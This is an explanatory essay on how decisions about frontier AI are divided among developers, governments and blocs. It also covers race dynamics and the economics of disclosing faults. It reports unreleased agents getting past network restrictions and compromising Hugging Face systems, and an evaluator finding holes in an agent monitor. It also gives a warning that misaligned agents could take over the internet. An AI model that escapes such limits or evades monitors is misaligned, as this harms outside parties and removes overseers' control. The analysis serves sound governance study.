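# Who should steer advanced AI: companies, governments and groups of states

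## The decisions to be assigned and the parties that claim them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Such models can write software, carry out long research tasks and find security holes in computer systems, and hospitals, armies and thieves can all use these abilities. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models. China has at least seven developers with strong models, according to a think-tank count cited in Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report for the Hudson Institute in Washington.

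The companies that build advanced AI models make most of the decisions about them. Governments and groups of states, such as the European Union, claim a growing share of those decisions on grounds of safety and national security. The dispute over who should steer advanced AI is largely about how to divide them.

### From training to release

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that start out more or less random. During training, thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the weights until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for following instructions, solving problems and refusing dangerous requests. Whoever has the finished weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away the refusals. The company that trains a frontier model and controls its weights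 is its developer.

Testing looks for dangerous abilities, for unwanted behaviour such as deception, and for holes in the safeguards. The developer's own staff do most of it. Some developers also let in outside evaluators, organisations independent of the company that test its models or review its safety work, and these do find things the staff have missed. David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal agents (models that act on their own over many steps). He discovered several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

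Developers use AI models inside the company before releasing them, and sometimes never release them at all. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how this internal use differs from what customers get. Engineers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may give a model write access to code or permission to launch training runs. The model can also change continuously, since no customer needs a stable version. The most important internal use is AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude, the company's model, takes a very active part in designing its successor.

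Release means giving people outside the company access, and it comes in degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access. In hosted access, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can restrict or withdraw it later. The developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and no one can recall the copies. A developer can also release one model in several forms. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a variant for the general public that is less able to attack computer systems.

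The stages overlap more than this order suggests. A model under test already runs on the company's machines, often with access to tools, so a test can itself do harm. Between May and July 2026, unreleased agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) retells the incident from the account of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

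### Six decisions

Someone has to decide what to train, how to test it, whether to use it internally, whether and to whom to release it, when to disclose a fault, and when to stop. A fault is a dangerous or unwanted behaviour of a model, or a failure of the safeguards around it. Disclosing a fault means telling someone outside the company, such as the affected party, a regulator or the public. Stopping can mean halting a training run or taking a model out of internal use or off the market, and a party that can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

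The six decisions need not all belong to the same party. For example, a government may be able to block a release without knowing what the developer runs internally. The table below shows roughly who held each decision in December 2026 for a developer based in the United States. The right-hand column covers only existing powers, because a legislature could change any row by passing a law.

| Decision | Who makes it today | Who can overrule them |
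|---|---|---|
| What to train | The developer's management | Its board. States can also limit a foreign developer's access to chips |
| How to test it | The developer, with any outside evaluators it lets in | Its board. A government can add tests of its own on models it gets to see |
| Whether to use it internally | The developer's management | Its board. California and the EU ask for reports on such use |
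| Whether and to whom to release it | The developer, increasingly after talks with the US government | The US government, through export controls; other states and blocs within their own markets |
| When to disclose a fault | The developer, usually the first to know | Legislatures, by setting deadlines; a whistleblower or the affected party, by speaking first |
| When to stop | The developer's management | Its board; for a released model, also the governments that can block a release; for weights already downloaded, nobody |

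The board of directors can overrule management on four of the six decisions, and the companies have recently promised to give it more responsibility. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of checking at each company that trains and deploys frontier models: controls on the model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure the problems are fixed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. Under this arrangement,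 an outsider can find a problem, but the highest body that can act on it is still part of the company.

The US government's formal powers over the release of AI models are weaker than its conduct suggests. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But ten days after Trump signed it, an export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users for some weeks.

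The law on internal use and disclosure mostly requires documentation. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a description of how the developer has used the model and expects to use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, but Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in either. Such deadlines do little about faults that the developer has not noticed or has classified as minor.

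### Three kinds of claimant and their levers

Companies hold a model's weights, employ the people who can train and repair it, and know what it has done. Even a government that wanted to take over a decision would need their cooperation to make it well. Control of the model also lets a company refuse a government's demands. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, but Anthropic declined to drop its limits on using the model for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

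States can influence AI developers through law, purchasing, chip exports and force. They can ban a practice or require a report. They can also stop buying from a company, as Trump did in that dispute when he told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips can slow developers in other countries, since training requires many chips. States can back these powers with force by searching an office or seizing a data centre on their own soil. Few states have all of these powers. Most have neither a frontier developer nor a chip industry, so they are left with law within their borders and their own purchasing.

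A bloc is a group of states that acts jointly on AI through shared law, as in the EU, or through an alliance or treaty. It can offer or deny access to a large market, and it can pool money, computing power and raw materials. The EU's AI Act relies on market access, since a company that wants European customers has to meet its terms. The *Pax Silica Declaration* concerns inputs. It is a statement of intent in which states affirm a shared interest in a reliable supply chain for AI, from energy and critical minerals upwards. Control over market access lets a bloc keep a model out but doesn't help it obtain one. Fried stresses this weakness in Europe's position, since European governments and firms depend on models that Washington or a handful of companies can withhold.

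In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Simon Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar in Singapore, argues that these levers fit the decisions badly because state authority "no longer maps neatly" onto the places where power over frontier AI lies. Private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A few companies in a few countries control the computing power, cloud services and model development. His example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states commit to making their own digital legislation comply with international law, but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

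Chesterman thinks states have some power over AI. American controls on advanced chips have restricted who can train a frontier model. But he adds an example of how quickly such power can lapse. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted the export of certain model weights, and its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

The June directive took two of the world's best models off the market between a Friday evening and the next morning, which seems to count against Chesterman's argument. Fried takes the events of 2026 as evidence that frontier models are passing from the companies' discretion to state authority. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the directive governed access to models already on sale. It did not determine what Anthropic would train next, and it did not cover Anthropic's own citizen employees. The mismatch Chesterman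 describes is widest early in a model's life, during training and internal use, and narrows as the model approaches the market.

### What control means

A party can have some power over an AI system without controlling it. Rosenbacke and colleagues say a person has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop and reverse the system, and if they face consequences for failing to act. Most parties meet only some of these conditions. Outside evaluators can examine a system and warn about it but cannot stop it. A government can order a model off the market, but it may have learned of the fault only because the company chose to disclose it. The developer's managers can usually detect, challenge and stop, but it is doubtful whether anyone will hold them accountable if they fail to act.

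Under this definition, an intervention counts only while it can still change the outcome, so control over an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights, has to come before it. The definition also assumes that the machine will stop when someone orders it to. Making sure that it does is a technical problem that no assignment of authority solves.

Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so their remedies should be read with some care. The definition is older than AI and would apply equally well to bank supervision. It is useful mainly for identifying promises that no outsider can enforce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. He may well mean it, but Anthropic alone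 would judge whether AI can be built safely, decide whether to stop and carry out the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count a stop as real until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation.

### Six tests for assigning a decision

Who should hold a decision depends on who could control it and what might go wrong if they did. Each party can be judged on six tests: knowledge, incentive, accountability, speed, reach across borders and risk of abuse.

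Knowledge here means understanding the model well enough to decide. The developer nearly always knows the most, though its lead is smaller than one might expect. For example, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

The incentive test is whether the party gains or loses by being careful. Developers have promised vast sums for computing, and each has rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed three steps towards it. The only step his company could take alone was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common limits among companies in democratic countries would need government support, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Only governments could reach an understanding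 with authoritarian states. A company that slows down alone risks losing its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on.

A party is accountable if somebody can make it explain its decisions and bear the consequences. Voters and courts can do this to a government, at least in a democracy. Fried uses this point against the companies, arguing that what counts as a weapon, or as meaningful human control of one, is a political and legal judgement that democracies have traditionally left to legislatures, courts and military authorities, whereas a supplier would make it in its terms of service.

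States can give orders quickly even when they are slow to write rules, so the usual view that they fail on speed is only partly right. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in Tolkien who needs a whole day to greet another tree. That is a fair description of legislation, but the June directive took effect overnight. An order given in haste may rest on thin evidence, and Anthropic complained that this one did.

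Reach across borders is the extent to which a decision holds wherever the model can do good or harm. A developer can withdraw its own hosted model worldwide but has no control over a rival's. A state has authority over its own territory and the companies based there, which is why an American order cut off users in Paris and no French order could have reconnected them. A bloc's authority extends only to its members, which are often few. Chesterman notes that in 2024 the UN counted seven states that had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives and about a hundred that had joined none.

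Risk of abuse is the risk that a party could use the power for other purposes. A company allowed to cut off service in a crisis has leverage over an elected government, and a government allowed to cut off a model has leverage over the company and over its own allies. A French state advisory council described the June suspension as the "kill switch" come true.

These tests can favour different parties, as with the decision whether to use a new model internally. The knowledge test favours the developer, because regulators cannot reliably establish for themselves which internal models exist. They learn about released models from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, but internal use, as Kwon and Casper observe, produces no such signals. The speed test also favours the developer, because a quarterly summary may describe a model that engineers have since changed many times.

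The state has a stronger claim than companies on incentives and accountability. Kwon and Casper consider the advantages of automating scarce expertise too valuable for companies to forgo, and customers and voters cannot object to something they have never heard of. Governments already supervise other dangerous industries; the US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. The state where a company's computers are located also has the most direct reach over them. But if an agent escaped from a test in California into a hospital network in Europe, the country harmed would have no inspectors in the building, and only an agreement between states would give it a say beforehand. All of these parties pose a risk of abuse. Charnock and colleagues list the misuse of powerful internal models by company insiders among the dangers, and a government with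 a permanent place inside the company could use the same models for its own ends.

Some failures are easier to repair than others, so the tests should not carry equal weight. Outsiders can learn about a model if they are given access to it, but a developer still has an interest in pressing on even when its managers resolve to be careful. For internal use, this favors leaving daily decisions with the developer while giving someone outside the power to inspect the model and halt it. Whether that outsider should be a government is less clear, and depends mostly on how far one trusts the particular government not to use its access for other purposes.

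## What companies, states and blocs gain and lose from caution

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate, in money, of a developer's interest in pressing on. The company must disclose its finances because it wants to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November 2026 it added its third-quarter results to its filing with the US securities regulator. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and a return to an operating loss. Revenue had grown by 1,127% in a year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and most of it came from customers who pay for each unit of text or data that a model processes.

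Anthropic's operating loss came mainly from a shortage of computing power. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) breaks down the change from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs it much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Computing and infrastructure took up 58% of revenue, or about $107 million a day. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but Sacra, an investment research firm, traces $21.9 billion of that to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The net loss therefore has little bearing on what caution costs.

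Anthropic's spending commitments matter more than its loss. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reports that the company, which plans to sell shares, has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has already ordered.

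### What a delay costs a company

A short pause costs less than these sums suggest. Existing models keep selling while a new one waits, and chips that stop training can serve customers instead. That would have helped a company that was renting extra capacity at a premium. Anthropic could also survive several months without a new model, since the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised.

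Delaying a model might stall Anthropic's growth. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay had kept sales flat, the company would have lost up to that much in one quarter and started the next from a lower base. Customers who pay by use can send their next task to a competitor's model, and Sacra reports that only about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of revenue over the previous twelve months. The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on what rivals release in the meantime, and most of it would disappear if they all waited too.

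OpenAI faces similar pressure from its investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic passed it in May at $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investors who buy at these prices are paying for future growth, so a company that slows down alone will find it harder to raise its next round of funding.

Both companies have nevertheless accepted some delay. After their agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Anthropic suspended the riskier parts of this training on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after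 Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of the training has since resumed. The companies lost real development time, but they accepted the delays after something had gone wrong, and for a matter of weeks.

Caution also protects a developer from the losses it would suffer in a disaster it caused, but those losses would be only part of the damage. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months, agents as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident but more capable might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and a company facing claims that large might be worth very little by the time its victims tried to collect. People who had no say in the risk or share in the profit would bear the rest of the loss.

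### Who inside a company can insist on caution

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual legal structures that are supposed to counter this pressure. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. As its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

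This duty gives directors a defence if shareholders complain that they sacrificed profit for safety, but it doesn't oblige them to stop anything. A board can also argue that humanity benefits most if a careful company keeps its lead, which is roughly what Anthropic believes. Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue over how directors balance profit and safety, so a hospital or a foreign government that fears a release has no standing to enforce the duty.

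The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their special class of shares lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They generally have no vote on other shareholder business, so the Trust cannot veto a particular model. It can elect directors who would block the model or remove directors who refuse to, but that takes time, and the trustees would first have to learn about the problem.

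Anthropic's seven founders will hold a separate share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors who wanted faster growth could not outvote them. The share protects the founders' choices, whether they want to slow down or speed up. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. His reading suggests that the Trust will matter most after enough of the founders have left.

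OpenAI too reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company and can appoint and replace its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms that let a safety committee of the Foundation order the company to hold back a release, and that require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety. On paper, this is a more direct check than Anthropic's Trust, but it is weakened because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began.

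Such bodies can make it easier for a company to be careful, but they do not reduce the advantage its rivals would gain. The Trust and the Foundation could each hold back only their own company's models.

### What states stand to gain and lose

A government has a broader interest in safety than a company because it is responsible for the hospitals, banks and power grids that a dangerous model might damage. But it also wants to use the abilities that make the model dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find thousands of security holes in networks thought to be secure. By June the company had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Council on Foreign Relations).

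Security concerns therefore make a government cautious about who gets a model, but much less cautious about how quickly developers build the next one. The June export directive fits this pattern, since it restricted access but not training. A government that uses AI for espionage or war wants the best models soon and wants its adversaries to get them late, if at all. It may care greatly about reliability, because a military system that ignores orders is useless, but it would prefer to achieve it without delay.

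Fear of China strengthens this preference. In a May 2026 paper describing two possible worlds in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape its rules and use the best models for large-scale repression. If that is right, losing the race would be nearly as bad as an accident. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the paper's premise that everything decisive will happen within about two years. In a longer contest, a delay of some months would do much less harm, because a country that fell behind could still catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, tighter limits on chips for its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't show the policy is wrong.

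Governments also lose economically if they slow AI down. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Even if he is only partly right, each year of delay means that some people suffer or die from diseases that could have been cured sooner. Officials also have narrower reasons to hesitate, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, governments depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

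Elections make politicians focus on the short term. Voters notice lost jobs, higher bills and a falling stock market, but not a disaster that regulation prevented, so a politician gets little credit for preventing one. In September, about seven weeks before the congressional elections, Amodei called for a slowdown. That same weekend, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. About two weeks later, he signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies. The accord let him show concern without imposing a delay that voters or investors would feel. A serious accident shortly before an election would probably push politicians towards caution, and perhaps towards a hasty ban.

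### What blocs stand to gain and lose

The European Union has less to lose from slower frontier AI development than the United States, since most of the profits and military advantages go elsewhere, but much of the danger would still reach it. On 14 September 2026, a council of economists, former policymakers and AI researchers, including Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, published a strategy for Europe, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. One of its five urgent objectives was resilience to AI crises like the OpenAI incident. That aim is sensible because the bloc expects to be harmed by accidents that start elsewhere and can do little to prevent them.

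Dependence on foreign models weakens the bloc's main threat, which is to close its market, because European firms that rely on those models would suffer from losing them. The more useful the models become, the more each side would lose from a break. If the bloc has no good substitute, it may back down first. Having its own model, even one somewhat behind the best, would make its rules more credible.

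Members also disagree about how much caution they want. France and Germany both had promising model developers when the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and in November 2023 they joined Italy in arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared between the Commission's proposal of the act in April 2021 and its entry into force in August 2024. Amodei complained in June 2026 that even early policy action lagged AI's progress by at least a year. A bloc faces each member's delays plus the time its members spend negotiating with each other.

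Treaties between rivals take even longer. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that the inspection systems behind nuclear arms control took decades to build, while training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A bloc can therefore want caution more consistently than its members do and still act too late to affect a particular model, and its rules mostly apply to models that someone else has already trained.

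### A race between two teams

How much one party loses by being cautious depends on what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but a more capable team can take more of them without falling behind.

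The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* measures the team's aversion to losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with *e* = 1 regards it as no better than a disaster.

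Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and expects very nearly *s* − *d*.

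The follower gains by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. If the leader kept its safety above that level, the follower would cut its own safety to get ahead, and the leader would have to cut its safety in response. The cuts stop at *s* = *d*/*e*, because below that level the leader would be running extra risk in a race it was already winning. If *d*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe, so *s* = 1.

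With a lead of 0.2 and an aversion to losing of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to reduce its safety to 0.2, and its expected value from winning would be 0.2. If it stays behind, its expected value is 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. The table shows how the results change with the lead and the aversion to losing.

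| Lead | Aversion to losing | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Halving the aversion to losing helps as much as doubling the lead. The fourth row is relevant to American policy towards China. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but a lead helps only if the team that holds it is willing to use it for safety. If the arguments for the controls also convince both countries that losing would be intolerable, the two effects can cancel out.

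When every team's capability is public, adding competitors raises the risk of disaster because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5 and the aversion to losing is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Under the same assumptions, the chance with two teams would be only 50% if neither knew any team's capability, including its own. A team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while teams without this information settle on a moderate level of safety. This is an argument against advertising capabilities, but not against disclosing faults, which the model does not cover.

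### What the model leaves out

In the model, developers race once for a single prize. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, earn money along the way and sometimes regain a lead they have lost, which should make losing any one round more bearable. Repeated releases also give companies a chance to learn from small accidents, whereas the model's only outcomes are complete success and disaster.

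In the model, safety always reduces speed, but some precautions have benefits that make up for the lost speed. A company whose agents obey instructions has a better product, and good security makes it harder for rivals to steal its weights. Because the model leaves out benefits like these, its results are too pessimistic.

Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how dangerous their own AI is, while real companies can only guess, and the least worried of them may take the fewest precautions. The model also leaves out everyone outside the race. A team that considers a disaster only slightly worse than a rival's victory might risk the lives of people who would consider it far worse. There is also no government in the model to enforce a minimum level of safety or check compliance with an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such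 as the assumption that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and they suggest trust-building, joint projects and agreements as ways to reduce the danger.

The percentages in Armstrong and colleagues' model are not forecasts, and nobody knows how to measure Anthropic's lead or OpenAI's aversion to losing on the model's scale. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so only an enforceable agreement helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be careful without an agreement if it is far enough ahead or if its rivals do not greatly mind losing.

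### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The calls followed several months of growing alarm. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei published his call on 12 September.

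Huamani (2026) collected the responses in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had earlier suggested that competitors get a week or two to examine each other's new models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but wanted to work through the details. He had already proposed an industry-funded standards body.

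All this is roughly what the model would predict for companies that fear both a disaster and losing the race. They would welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone but avoid a large one of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access, which need not slow training much, but neither promised to stay behind if the other went ahead. Six weeks later Anthropic filed to go public, and Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. The pauses after the summer's incidents also fit the model, since a company with a small lead can pause briefly without losing it.

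Still, this is weak confirmation, because companies that did not believe in the danger but wanted to look responsible might have said the same things and made the same easy promises.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that each company can set its own pace and already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces significant liability. In the model, this is true only if the leader is far enough ahead or the others hardly mind losing. Zuckerberg would presumably answer that training safely slows a company less than the model assumes. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the competitors and might well sell fewer in a slower race, also opposed a coordinated slowdown and said that market forces were enough.

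### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Critics quickly accused the July signatories of trying to capture the regulators and of asking Washington to stop work that their companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists these objections and finds merit in all of them. A common speed limit could preserve the companies' current ranking, which would benefit the leader. Expensive tests burden a newcomer more than a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Agreements between competitors to limit output also usually draw antitrust scrutiny. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

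*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a different criticism, aimed at Anthropic's "race to the top", a strategy in which its good practices attract recruits and so force competitors to copy them. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore also drawing its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence, which is not worthwhile if its own standards are too low. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes makes such sacrifices when it should and sometimes does not.

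Self-interest alone doesn't discredit companies' calls to slow down. If the danger is real, the companies in the race would be better off slowing down together, so they would likely ask for it. Leading companies that wanted to keep out competitors would likely make the same request, so the terms they would accept are more informative. A standards body that the leading companies pay for gives them influence over their own examiner. By contrast, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with every new safety law, and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws. Neither measure would help Anthropic much in keeping out rivals.

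The hardest case is his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. The limit would restrict Anthropic too. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The proposal and the plan are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit that binds everyone and intends to keep racing until one exists. That makes the proposal more credible as policy, but gives no reason to expect Anthropic to observe the limit alone.

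## Estimating whether a developer will report a fault early

Rivals largely determine whether a developer slows down, but its decision to report a fault in its own model depends more on what other people are likely to find out. Economists have studied such decisions since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods and managers of listed companies. Their results also give a rough way to predict what an AI developer will do.

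### Why silence might not pay

According to an economic argument known as unravelling, firms will disclose bad news even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may stay silent but may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

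The same reasoning applies to an AI model that customers cannot inspect. Suppose a model is worth $40, $30, $20 or $10 a month to a customer, depending on how well its safeguards work. The four values are equally common, and each developer knows its own model's value and can prove it for free.

- If every developer keeps quiet, customers pay the average, $25. The developer with the $40 model does better by proving its quality.
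- Customers now know that a silent developer's model is worth $30, $20 or $10, so they pay $20. The $30 developer speaks up.
- The average for silent developers falls to $15, and the $20 developer speaks up too.
- Only the $10 developer is left, and its silence gives it away.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but not falsify them. If the market for frontier models worked this way, governments would hardly need to require reporting, because customers would treat a missing test result as a failed test.

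Milgrom also pointed out that the argument depends on the buyer being able to check both the facts the salesman reports and his claim to have reported everything he knows. In another version of the model, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of information. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A customer who reads only the summary of a developer's safety report is in a similar position.

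### Why some developers stay silent anyway

Disclosure usually costs a firm something, and Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the argument in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, gives the example of information that competitors or employees could use against the firm. A manager then publishes only news good enough to justify the cost, and the higher the cost, the better the news has to be.

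Suppose proving a model's quality costs $8 per customer a month. The $40 developer would be left with $32, which is more than the $25 it would get if every developer stayed silent. Once the $40 developer has proved its quality, the $30 developer would get $20 by staying silent, so it also does better by proving its quality and keeping $22. The $20 developer would then be left with $12 if it proved its quality and $15 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent and customers cannot tell it from the worst developer.

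If customers already expected the $20 developer to speak, they would pay only $10 for a silent developer's model, and the developer would prefer the $12 it gets by speaking. Speaking and staying silent are therefore both stable outcomes. Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove that when a model of this kind has two stable outcomes, firms as a group do better in the one with less disclosure. Developers as a group would therefore gain if customers came to expect little disclosure.

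Zhu notes that information may become less useful to competitors as it ages, which gives a manager a reason to report late. A manager may also hold back bad news, hoping that good news will turn up to offset it. For a developer with a fault, the obvious good news would be a fix.

A firm may withhold information even when disclosure costs it nothing, if outsiders do not know whether it has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none.

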